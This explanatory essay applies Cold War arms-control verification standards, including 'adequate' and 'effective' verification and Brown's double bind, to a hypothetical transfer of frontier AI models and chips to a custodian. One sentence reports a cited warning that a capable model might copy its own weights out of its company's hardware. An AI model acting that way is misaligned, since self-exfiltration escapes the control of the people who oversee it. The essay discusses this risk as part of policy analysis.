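# How much verification a transfer of AI control needs: the adequate and effective standards

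## What has to be verified when control of frontier AI changes hands?

In a control transfer, one lab, state or body hands its frontier AI models, the most capable that exist at the time, to another. The chips that run the models usually go with them. The lab or state that gives up control is the transferring party, and whoever receives it is the custodian. A government might take over the models of its own companies, or rival states might place their best systems with a body they run together. The other parties then have to decide how sure they need to be that the transferring party kept nothing back.

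*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a domestic transfer of control, in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area) into one project under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this is likely or desirable, but recommends that such a project include a team to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI.

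The international case has a precedent. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, for the United States, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would run every phase of atomic energy. The United States would yield national control to it in stages, as each stage of international control began to work. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and methods to ensure that states observed it afterward. *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Allan Krass's 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the same disagreement through the next four decades of talks. American negotiators thought a promise to disarm was empty without assured control, while Soviet negotiators thought inspection without disarmament was close to spying.

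### What the custodian receives

A working frontier model depends on weights, chips, code and staff. The weights are billions or trillions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. The chips are specialized processors, and data centers hold thousands of them. The code trains the model and runs it for users. The staff know which training methods worked, which failed, and how to repair a training run that goes wrong.

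These four do not change hands in the same way. A custodian can take physical possession of a data center. Staff can move to a new employer, but they keep their knowledge, and with enough chips and time they could train a similar model again. Weights and code are files. The weights matter most because they hold the result of the expensive training run, and anyone who has them, the software and enough chips can use the model immediately.

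Someone who hands over a model's weights, unlike a state that gives up a missile, can keep an identical copy. A custodian can therefore receive a genuine set of weights without learning how many other copies exist. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The drive looks the same whatever it holds, and if its owner has encrypted it, even an inspector who reads the contents sees only random-looking data.

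Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. The Soviet Union fielded two missiles with identical first stages, the SS-20 and the SS-25, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this case with AI and notes that software "leaves nothing to weigh or count". It suggests starting with computing resources, which do leave a measurable footprint. Chips take up space, draw power and give off heat, and someone made and sold them. A stored copy of the weights does nothing until its holder runs it on chips, and the number of chips needed depends on what the holder wants the model to do.

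Copies can also get out without the transferring party's consent. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that without government help it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a sufficiently capable model might send its own weights out of the company's hardware. So even an honest transferring party's list of copies may be incomplete. Here, "retained model" means only a copy of a capable model's weights that the transferring party secretly keeps.

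### A hypothetical handover

Suppose a state with some of the world's best AI models agrees with its rivals to hand those models, and its declared chips, to a joint custodian that they all govern. No state has made such an agreement. The state first declares its models, the data centers that hold copies of them, and the number and location of its advanced chips. It then hands over the weights and the sites, and promises to delete every other copy.

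The custodian's staff run the models and find that they perform as described. They count the chips, and the count matches the list. They still need to know whether the state kept a copy of a model and enough chips to run it. The checks so far don't help much with this, because a cheating state would have passed them too. It would have good reason to make the declared part of the handover flawless.

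### Monitoring, verification and the missing line in the list

People often use "verification" for the whole process of checking on a treaty partner, as the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes, but strictly the word refers to a judgment made at the political level. Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a report for the US Congress, describes the sequence. The treaty defines which forces and activities comply. Monitoring systems collect data, using satellites and radars outside the country and inspectors and sensors inside it. Analysts sort the data, compare sources and try to resolve ambiguities, though they don't always succeed. Political leaders then evaluate the resulting evidence and decide whether the other country has complied. Woolf writes that at this stage "verification is almost always a matter of judgment". If the leaders conclude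 that the country has not complied, they choose a response, which may start with a request for an explanation.

In the hypothetical handover, monitoring would produce electricity readings, chip sales records, satellite images and interviews with engineers. Verification would begin when the custodian's members looked at an unexplained power load in an industrial park and had to decide whether it was a hidden data center and whether it was serious enough to act on. They might well disagree. SIPRI's *Verification*, the opening chapter of Krass's book, defines verification as demonstrating compliance by means of evidence, then raises the question of whether the Soviet Union had to satisfy the US President or the Senate. A joint custodian has more audiences, since each member government and each legislature behind it could want a different amount of reassurance from the same evidence.

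A declaration can be incorrect, because something in it is false, or incomplete, because it leaves something out. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, makes the same distinction when it assesses states' declarations. An inspector can test correctness by going to a listed building and counting what is there. Completeness is much harder to test, because the inspector has to search for unlisted buildings without knowing where to look. If the party handing over control keeps a model and doesn't declare it, the declaration is incomplete even if everything in it is true.

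The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed on this point in 1961, when they signed a joint statement of principles for disarmament negotiations. As SIPRI recounts, the American adviser John McCloy at once attached the condition that verification show both that the agreed reductions took place and that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage". His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, answered that Moscow favored strict control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". In effect, inspectors could watch weapons being destroyed but could not count the forces and weapons that remained.

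Zorin's position was self-serving, but it also reflected a real concern. Inspectors looking for undeclared weapons have to enter places that contain other secrets, and the data one agency uses to confirm compliance can help another aim its missiles. AI inspections would carry a similar risk. Inspectors who search a state's computers for a hidden copy may come across military plans or commercial secrets. The state therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse them, even if it may also have an illegitimate one, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

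### Why nobody can prove that nothing was kept

Inspectors can prove a violation by finding a working copy of a surrendered model in an undeclared building and showing that the transferring party put it there. If they find nothing, either there is no copy or they missed one. More searching makes a missed copy less likely but cannot rule it out, because a copy could be hidden on any drive in any safe, at home or abroad.

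The transferring party cannot settle the matter either, because even a state that has kept nothing has no document or demonstration that would prove it. It can open a site to inspectors, but that clears only that site. It can wipe a drive in front of witnesses, but they won't know whether someone copied it beforehand. It can produce access logs, but its own staff kept them.

A short calculation shows what a clean search is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the transferring party kept a model. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the search finds a retained model if there is one. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is still hidden after the search has found nothing is

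*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If the initial suspicion *p* is 20 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 11 percent when the detection probability *d* is 50 percent, 2.4 percent when *d* is 90 percent, and about 0.25 percent when *d* is 99 percent. The suspicion reaches zero only if *d* is exactly 1, meaning the search could not have missed anything, or if *p* was already zero. Any remaining suspicion gives rise to the residual risk, the danger that remains after verification has found nothing.

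The formula treats *d* as a known number, which can make inspections look more reliable than they are. Inspectors can estimate how often they would find a model hidden in ways they have thought of, for instance by having colleagues hide test copies. They cannot do this for methods they haven't thought of, and a careful cheater would look for such a method. Repeating the search doesn't fully solve this problem, because each search may miss the same hiding places. Four independent searches, each with a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden copy, would all miss it only about 6 percent of the time. If all four look in the same places with the same instruments, they may do little better than one.

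Treaty drafters can make the search easier. Woolf describes "collateral constraints", extra rules meant to make compliance easier to judge, such as a requirement that all restricted forces stay in specified facilities. An agreement on AI could require that every advanced chip sit at a declared site. An undeclared cluster of chips would then be a violation whatever was running on it, and inspectors could look for buildings and power lines instead of a file. The completeness problem would remain, but it would apply to hardware rather than weights.

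Arms control practitioners met the same limit with weapons. Krass's study found, in SIPRI's summary, that mobile and easily concealed weapons might outpace the means of finding them, and that "verification cannot promise to detect all violations". The study therefore based the standard on violations large enough to matter militarily. The same idea underlies adequate verification, the US test of the 1970s, which required that such violations be detected in time for an effective response. It also underlies effective verification, the stricter version that followed in the 1980s.

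### The diplomatic position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no lab or state has announced a transfer of its frontier models to an international custodian, and no treaty provides for one. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are at a much earlier stage. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that they held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then no others for more than two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the dialogue.

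China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's report of the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), mentions no limits on models or chips and no inspections.

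The November announcements went a little further. Before leaving for the summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still did not make clear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. At the summit, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

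Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he argued that American labs must keep their technological lead, which suggests that a transfer of control is still distant.

Technical work on verification is under way, some of it done jointly by Chinese and Western researchers. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that each side could check. They caution that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing. Meanwhile, New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads,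 expired in February 2026. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

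## What did adequate and effective verification mean in the Cold War?

Until the late 1960s the United States had little need to say how much verification was enough. As SIPRI points out, its earlier arms control agreements with the Soviet Union were either easy to check from a distance, like the partial ban on nuclear tests, or covered matters where verification seemed unimportant, like the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in 1969, dealt with weapons that both countries valued, so American officials had to decide what undetected cheating they could tolerate.

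### The wording, from 1969 to 2004

In July 1969, President Nixon sent written instructions to his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, saying he would accept limits on American forces only if he was sure of detecting Soviet violations "in sufficient time to protect our security interests" (*Letter From President Nixon*). He conceded that complete assurance might be impossible, but said the margin of uncertainty had to be reasonable and that he would decide what was reasonable. He also wanted persuasive public evidence of Soviet compliance, as well as evidence of any violation, because he hoped to spare the country and later presidents continuing disputes over Soviet conduct.

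The word "adequate" does not appear in this letter, although SIPRI attributes the phrase "adequately verifiable" to Nixon's charge to the delegation. Smith left Nixon a letter the same day, in which he considered what to do if a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles could not be "verified adequately".

In its *Arms Control and Disarmament Act Amendments of 1977*, the US Congress called adequate verification "an indispensable part" of any arms control agreement, but did not define it. The House had proposed "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it thought the word less ambiguous. Congress also told the director of the US arms control agency to report how well the country could verify each element of a significant proposal by national technical means. These are the satellites, radars and listening posts that a state operates from outside the other's territory. Although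 "adequate" was supposedly a relaxed standard, the director had to assume in these reports that the other side could use every form of concealment the treaty did not expressly prohibit. The current law keeps that assumption.

The executive branch defined adequate verification. In February 1978 the State Department told the Senate that some cheating might go undetected under the coming SALT II treaty, but that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) summarized this report and answered that a treaty the Soviets could evade even partially would have much poorer prospects in Congress. The best-known version of the definition came from the SALT II hearings in 1979, where a treaty was considered adequately verifiable if American intelligence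 would detect any cheating that posed "a significant military risk" or affected the strategic balance, "in time for the United States to respond effectively". According to SIPRI, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all used this definition or one very close to it.

The Soviet Union never published its own minimum standard for verification. Its principles, as Ambassador Viktor Issraelyan listed them in 1981, mostly limited how far inspectors could go. But he also said that, with modern technology, no reasonably serious violation could stay hidden for long. American defenders of SALT made a similar argument to the Senate.

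The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective". Eugene Rostow, its first director of the arms control agency, said the United States would no longer confine negotiations to what national technical means could detect. It would begin with limits that mattered strategically, then work out how to verify them. Rostow also wanted provisions that would reveal actual threats to American security in good time and "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". Allan Krass, who wrote the SIPRI study, noticed that setting the limits first and working out verification later was essentially what Issraelyan had asked for.

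Later writers most often quote the definition of "effective verification" that Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave at the 1988 Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He had already set out most of it on December 15, 1987, a week after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. Nitze (1987), in *Beyond the Summit*, told the National Press Club that the United States wanted to be sure the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to detect such a violation in time to respond. He said this was what the president meant by effective verification. At the hearings he added that the response must "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, takes the definition from a 1992 Senate report, and the New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* repeats it.

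Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition in 1992, at the hearings on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). He added, as Hafemeister records, that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. In *Verification, Compliance, and Compliance Enforcement*, Paula DeSutter (2004), then Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance, said that "effectively verifiable" meant "reasonable confidence under the circumstances" that the United States would detect noncompliance in time either to have it reversed or to reduce the threat and deny the violator its benefits. The term, she said, had never meant certainty of detection.

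| Source | What must come to light | How soon | What else is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon, 1969 | Soviet failure to observe the limits | In time to protect US security interests | Public evidence of compliance; a reasonable margin of uncertainty |
| SALT II definition, 1979 (SIPRI) | Cheating that poses a significant military risk or affects the strategic balance | In time to respond effectively | Nothing further |
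| Rostow, early 1980s (SIPRI) | Violations that actually threaten US security | In a timely manner | Fewer ambiguous situations |
| Nitze, 1987–88 (Nitze; Hafemeister) | Militarily significant violations | In time to respond effectively | The response denies the violator the benefit |
| Baker, 1992 (Hafemeister) | Militarily significant violations | In time to respond effectively | Detection of patterns of marginal violations |
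| DeSutter, 2004 | Noncompliance, with its risks taken into account | In time to reverse it, or to reduce the threat and deny the benefit | A judgment that includes the parties' compliance history |

Every row includes timely response. The SALT II definition and Nitze's also explicitly include military significance, and Rostow's "actual threats" means much the same thing. Fetter (1998) adopted the combined test of timely response and military significance as the general standard for calling an agreement verifiable, and Woolf still described "effectively verifiable" in these terms in 2011.

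DeSutter's version fits least closely, since she spoke of noncompliance in general and treated the risk it created as one of several factors. The others were the parties' compliance history, the difficulty of responding, the terms of the agreement and America's own means of detection. The arms control agency had published a similar list in 1976, at the height of the "adequate" period, including the degree of friendship or hostility between the states, the risk posed by violations, the ease of responding to them and the political benefits of the treaty. DeSutter kept most of the 1976 list but left out the political benefits.

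### What the new word added

Reagan's officials worried more about ambiguity than their predecessors had. Under the SALT definition, the United States could tolerate an unanswered question about a shed or silo if the answer could not affect the strategic balance. Reagan's officials thought such questions were harmful in themselves, because disputes over compliance made later negotiations harder even when the two sides settled them. They proposed simpler treaties, or more Soviet cooperation with monitoring, which one of them described as a "litmus test" of Moscow's seriousness.

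Krass accepted the aim but doubted the remedies. A government that signed only unambiguously verifiable treaties would have to give up on a chemical weapons ban and a complete nuclear test ban. He also thought that more sensitive monitoring could make matters worse. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the SIPRI study, he warned that a system built to guarantee detection would pick up too much and become overloaded with ambiguous findings.

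People most often associate "effective" verification with on-site inspection. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) described the new standard as a stricter test that emphasized inspection on the ground. Dewey noted that the SALT agreements had counted launchers instead of warheads because the United States could not count warheads without inspections that Moscow refused. The INF Treaty gave inspectors the right to count missiles, watch their destruction and return to former missile sites at short notice. The United States would also monitor the output of the plant that had assembled the banned SS-20.

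The demand for inspection was much older than the new word, however. According to SIPRI's study, 20 of 22 American verification proposals up to about 1980 included some intrusive monitoring, as did 6 of 9 Soviet ones. Some of the American proposals were probably not meant to succeed. Smith recalled that Nixon had told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning multiple-warhead missiles. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse.

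When the Soviets began to accept inspectors, the United States had reservations too. William Colby, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, had already remarked that Lockheed would not like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. In August 1987 the administration dropped several demands, including one for short-notice inspection at all declared facilities. Nitze explained that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against a hidden missile, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American soil was not in the country's interest.

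The third demand was for positive evidence that the other side was complying. Krass illustrates it with Philip Farley's remark that the United States needed a positive assessment that a treaty was being carried out, not only a finding of no important violations. But Farley made the remark in an essay defending the verifiability of SALT II, and Nixon had asked for much the same in 1969. In the 1980s, more of this evidence became available. An inspector who watches workers cut up a missile has proof that one missile is gone, though not that the other side declared all its missiles.

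Krass concluded that the distinction between "adequate" and "effective" verification was "little more than a semantic and symbolic device" for breaking with earlier administrations. Any verification leaves some ambiguity, so officials would still have to decide how much they could tolerate. In Dewey's account, the change was substantial, because the Reagan administration had concluded that the verification provisions of SALT II and the 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests were not effective.

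Krass seems right about the definition, since Nitze's 1987 wording would have worked just as well in the SALT II hearings. But Krass published in 1985, before the INF Treaty, and practice then changed more than he expected. According to Thielmann's *New START Verification* (2010), by 1991 START provided for twelve types of on-site inspection, five of them at short notice, and for data exchanges in hundreds of categories. This change came partly from American insistence and partly from Gorbachev, without whose consent there would have been no inspections. The two countries were gathering far more evidence by then, but they still needed to catch only militarily significant violations.

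### Harold Brown's double bind

Both standards allow small violations to escape, so their defenders had to explain why that was safe. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, gave the standard explanation in his testimony on SALT II. He said that a "double bind" deterred the Soviet Union from cheating. His reasoning ran as follows:

1. The more weapons a state adds in secret, the more it gains militarily and the more signs it leaves for others to find.
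2. To stay hidden, a violation must be so small that it has no military significance. It would then hardly be worth the political risk of being caught.
3. A violation large enough to affect the military balance would come to light early enough for the United States to take whatever action it needed.
4. A Soviet leader who weighs costs and benefits therefore has no good reason to cheat on either scale.

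Brown's argument depends on how the smallest violation that matters militarily (*S*) compares with the smallest that the other side would reliably detect in time (*V*). His conclusion follows only if *V* is no larger than *S*. If *V* is larger, a state can choose a violation between the two, which would matter militarily but might not be detected in time. Verification does not inherently guarantee that *V* is small enough. Brown could rely on it because of some facts about nuclear forces in 1979 that his argument left mostly unstated.

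The arsenals were enormous, so a small amount of cheating made little military difference. In a 1984 proposal described by SIPRI, Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi considered a ban on producing nuclear explosives adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production larger than 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. About 1 percent a year could therefore go undetected, equal to 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or 1 tonne of plutonium. This was little compared with the existing stockpile, but enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown himself saw the political problem, and said that a president who called that adequate would probably end up on the front page of *The New York Times*. If each side had owned only a few dozen weapons, the same secret production would have been a military catastrophe as well. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's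 science adviser, had drawn a curve showing that the need for inspection rises as arsenals shrink.

Brown also assumed rough parity. If both countries are about equally strong and each could retaliate after any attack, a few dozen extra missiles do not change the balance, but they might if one side is already close to being able to disarm the other. His critics did not accept that the balance was so stable. Thielmann recalls that Nitze warned in 1976 of an "impending strategic imbalance", though Thielmann judges that the United States was then widening its lead in warhead numbers and accuracy.

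The third assumption was that a build-up would be slow. A state needs years to produce and deploy a significant missile force, and many of the steps are visible from space. For the double bind to hold, the other side must be able to detect the build-up and respond before the violator gains a real advantage. If a secret build-up takes five years and satellites reveal it after two, the other side has three years to catch up, but the same satellites would be of little use against a build-up that took three months.

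Even some critics of SALT accepted part of this reasoning. When American satellites found about 150 unfamiliar silos at Soviet missile fields in 1973, Moscow described them as launch control facilities. The 1978 Heritage Foundation paper, which was generally suspicious of Soviet conduct, called it implausible that the Soviets would risk installing 150 illegal missiles knowing that such a large program could not go undetected. It treated small advantages that might add up as a greater concern.

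Dewey rejected the argument more completely. Supporters of SALT had believed that the chance of detection deterred violations, that cheating was irrational, and that any secret gains would not matter. Dewey answered that the Soviets had since committed violations, often militarily significant ones. He also objected that detecting a violation does not ensure a firm response. Fred Iklé had identified this problem in 1961, and Brown's third step does not address it.

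The INF Treaty needed a somewhat different argument because it banned an entire class of missiles, leaving no large permitted force that would make a few hidden ones insignificant. Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide an INF missile somewhere on their territory. But he argued that they could not keep up a militarily significant capability without testing the missiles, training troops to use them and maintaining bases, all of which the United States would notice. The protection therefore came from the visible activity that a weapon needs rather than from the number of weapons, although large arsenals still helped, since NATO would keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after the treaty took effect.

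Nitze's version is the closer precedent for a control transfer, where the worry is also that someone has secretly kept something. But neither version applies to AI unless someone first shows that a retained model is useless on a small scale, slow to yield an advantage, or dependent on activity that outsiders can see.

### Three schools of verification

The SIPRI study borrows a classification of American attitudes from the analyst Glenn Buchan, who divided them into "substantive", "legalistic" and "metaphysical" schools.

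Members of the substantive school judged a violation by its military effect and relied on the double bind. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of several violations in 1984, Gerard Smith replied that the violations had no substantial military significance and had not changed the military balance.

The legalistic school held that every violation mattered, even one with no military effect. They thought a state's care over small provisions showed whether it could be trusted with large ones, and that a small violation might be a deliberate test of the other side's resolve. Krass objected that this view requires closer monitoring, produces more false alarms, and leaves political leaders to deal with a stream of minor accusations. He also found it inconsistent, because legalists treated a treaty as a contract, yet many of them presumed that the Soviets would probably cheat, while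 American courts presume that the accused is innocent.

According to Krass, the metaphysical school began from suspicion and could see even strict compliance as sinister. Its best-known statement comes from Amrom Katz, a specialist in aerial reconnaissance: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." People called this Katz's "theorem", and it circulated widely among conservative critics of SALT.

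Krass replied that the remark was a tautology, not a theorem. To hide something successfully means that nobody finds it, so the remark is true by definition. It would be equally true if the Soviets had hidden a thousand missiles or none, so it gives no reason to believe either. Krass thought that constantly repeating it could only sustain suspicion and fear.

This is somewhat hard on Katz. A tautology can still remind people of something they tend to forget, in this case that a list of past discoveries does not show how much the searchers missed. Krass nearly conceded this later in the same chapter, where he called the remark another way of saying that nobody can prove the absence of violations. The mistake is to treat the possibility of a hidden missile as evidence that there is one. In terms of Bayes' rule, Katz's remark is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that the detection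 probability is high, but it is no reason to raise the initial suspicion.

The metaphysical school asked the Soviet Union to prove that it was not cheating. Since no state can prove this, a government that insists on such proof will find every treaty unverifiable. One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs. Brown would react if her husband came home and said he had been adequately faithful. Brown answered that it would "depend upon the alternative offered". Krass took the point seriously because, without some agreed idea of adequacy, there would be no arms control.

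Krass placed the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations between the substantive and legalistic schools, and Reagan's between the legalistic and the metaphysical. His placement of Reagan fits the early 1980s better than Reagan's later years in office. By December 1987, Nitze was defending Reagan's treaty with a substantive argument and admitting that the Soviets might hide a missile.

### Military doctrine behind the disagreement

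Disagreements about verification usually began with disagreements about what nuclear weapons were for. Smith held that their main purpose was to deter the other side from using its own. Under this doctrine, called assured destruction, a country is safe as long as it can retaliate devastatingly after any attack. It can ignore threats from a somewhat larger arsenal and tolerate sizable shifts in the balance. The threshold *S* is then high, so satellites that miss a few dozen missiles are good enough.

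Others believed that a lead in nuclear weapons was useful even if nobody fired them, because the stronger side could use it to coerce the weaker in a crisis. Nitze held this view when he opposed SALT II in 1979. He argued that if nothing beyond a minimum deterrent was significant, then none of the treaty's limits were significant either. This is a fair objection to the substantive school, since a government that negotiates a ceiling presumably thinks it matters whether the other side exceeds it. For those who valued small advantages, *S* was low, so monitoring had to catch much smaller violations.

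In 1976 President Ford invited a group of outside experts, including Nitze, to write an alternative assessment of Soviet military power, known as the Team B report. It was far more alarming than the intelligence agencies' own estimates. Thielmann, of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, traces the elaborate provisions of START to officials who shared that outlook. They feared the largest Soviet missiles, which could lift nearly four times as many warheads as the treaty attributed to each, so they wanted to limit lifting power as well as numbers. To check that limit, the United States needed the data that missiles transmit during test flights. Limits on mobile launchers similarly led to inspections of missile bases and permanent monitors at a missile factory. Thielmann adds that the CIA's estimates of Soviet missile accuracy and bomber range later proved much better than Team B's.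 If so, part of the verification system addressed dangers that its designers had overestimated.

In SIPRI's concluding chapter, Krass wrote that arguments about verification were very often stand-ins for disagreements about doctrine and about whether arms control was desirable at all. He thought it would be better to debate those openly. The parties to a control transfer could face a similar problem. A government that regards a few months' lead in AI as harmless would accept a much less thorough search than one that expects such a lead to be decisive, and better inspection technology would not resolve their disagreement.

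Doctrine explains only part of the disagreement. The legalists' claim that small violations reveal a state's intentions does not depend on any particular view of what nuclear weapons are for. Someone who fully accepted assured destruction could still want to know about a pattern of minor cheating, since the state may be preparing to cheat on something larger or testing what its rivals can detect. The criterion Baker added in 1992 covers such a pattern, but Krass's preferred standard does not, because it counts only militarily significant violations.

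## How did the standard fare when states cheated or disarmed?

If Brown's double bind was sound, states should rarely have cheated, and their rivals should have caught any large violation in time to respond. Four known violations test this prediction. The cases of South Africa, Iraq and Syria are closer to a control transfer, because each state said it had given up a weapon and outsiders had to judge whether it had given up all of it.

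### Violations of the missile treaties

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors toward incoming warheads. Such radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defense, so a new one could be the first sign of an illegal network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

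In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, according to Podvig, a historian of the Russian early-warning system. An American satellite first spotted it in July 1983, after several years of construction. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay to cloud and long Arctic nights. Satellites of the time could pick out objects four inches across, and the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) gives the radar's height as 30 stories.

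The Soviets seem to have broken the treaty to save money. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon retells the decision from a book by two former Soviet arms control experts. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defense minister and the General Staff preferred the cheaper inland site. The government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced the wrong way. Brown had assumed that Soviet leaders would weigh military gain against the risk of exposure, but they considered construction costs and apparently did not foresee the political trouble.

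American officials disagreed about how much the radar mattered. Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle called such radars the foundation of any nationwide missile defense. The CIA thought this one could be quite vulnerable, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), although its tracking data could have fed a defensive system. Hafemeister later judged the radar a clear violation without military significance.

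The American response was slow and entirely diplomatic. The Pentagon sought no money for countermeasures such as decoys, and in 1988 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed declaring a "material breach" of the ABM Treaty. The Soviets had stopped work on the radar in October 1987. They then offered to dismantle it if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In September 1989 they dropped the condition, and demolition began the following May, almost seven years after the satellite found the site. The United States could safely wait because the radar never went into operation and could not have stopped a warhead without interceptors.

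In the next case, the Soviet Union gave Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany 24 SS-23 missiles each about two years before signing the INF Treaty in 1987, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). It then declared and destroyed 239 others, leaving 72 of the 311 missiles, nearly a quarter, out of its declaration. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its share.

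Moscow said it had broken no rule because it had transferred the missiles before signing and the three recipients were not parties to the treaty. The legal question, according to DeSutter in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), was whether the Soviet Union still "possessed" the missiles. American investigators found that each one had a connecting section that would let it carry a nuclear warhead. The first Bush administration concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's rules on elimination. But American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements. Hafemeister says this was partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershing missiles, which the United States jointly controlled.

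The missiles made little military difference. Their number equaled about 4 percent of the 1,846 that the Soviets destroyed under the treaty, and by the time they were discovered, Moscow was losing control of its allies. The United States spent the next decade pressing the new owners to destroy them. Slovakia finished destroying its missiles in October 2000, and Bulgaria did not sign an agreement to destroy its own until May 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

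A transferring party could do something similar by giving an ally a copy of a model before its declaration has to be accurate. The party's list of the copies it holds would then be true, and inspectors who visited every site on its territory would find nothing wrong.

Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was harder to identify as a violation because each of its tests could pass as legal. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, but it let a state test a missile of that range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at ranges well beyond 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher at ranges below 500 kilometers. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes this method and dates the start of development to about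 the mid-2000s. Analysts had to connect the two series of tests before they could show a violation.

American officials saw activity that worried them as early as 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested that the delay might have arisen because intelligence agencies disagreed about the missile's range, or because no test exceeded 500 kilometers until 2012 or 2013. Coats's account four years later fits the first explanation better.

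Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, so the United States had almost two and a half years' public warning, but it made little use of that time. *Can the INF Treaty Survive?* (Thielmann 2017) records that the treaty's commission for compliance disputes met in November 2016 for the first time since 2003. Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published the missile's designation, then said its range was too short to violate the treaty. In January 2019, Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away because nobody can determine a missile's range from its canister. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

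James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Senator John McCain called the deployment "a significant military threat" to American forces in Europe, according to PBS's *Russia deployed banned missile, U.S. general says*. The standard could not settle their disagreement. Russia already had similar missiles on ships, which the treaty allowed, but a ground-launched version was cheap and easy to hide, and it left the naval ones free for other uses.

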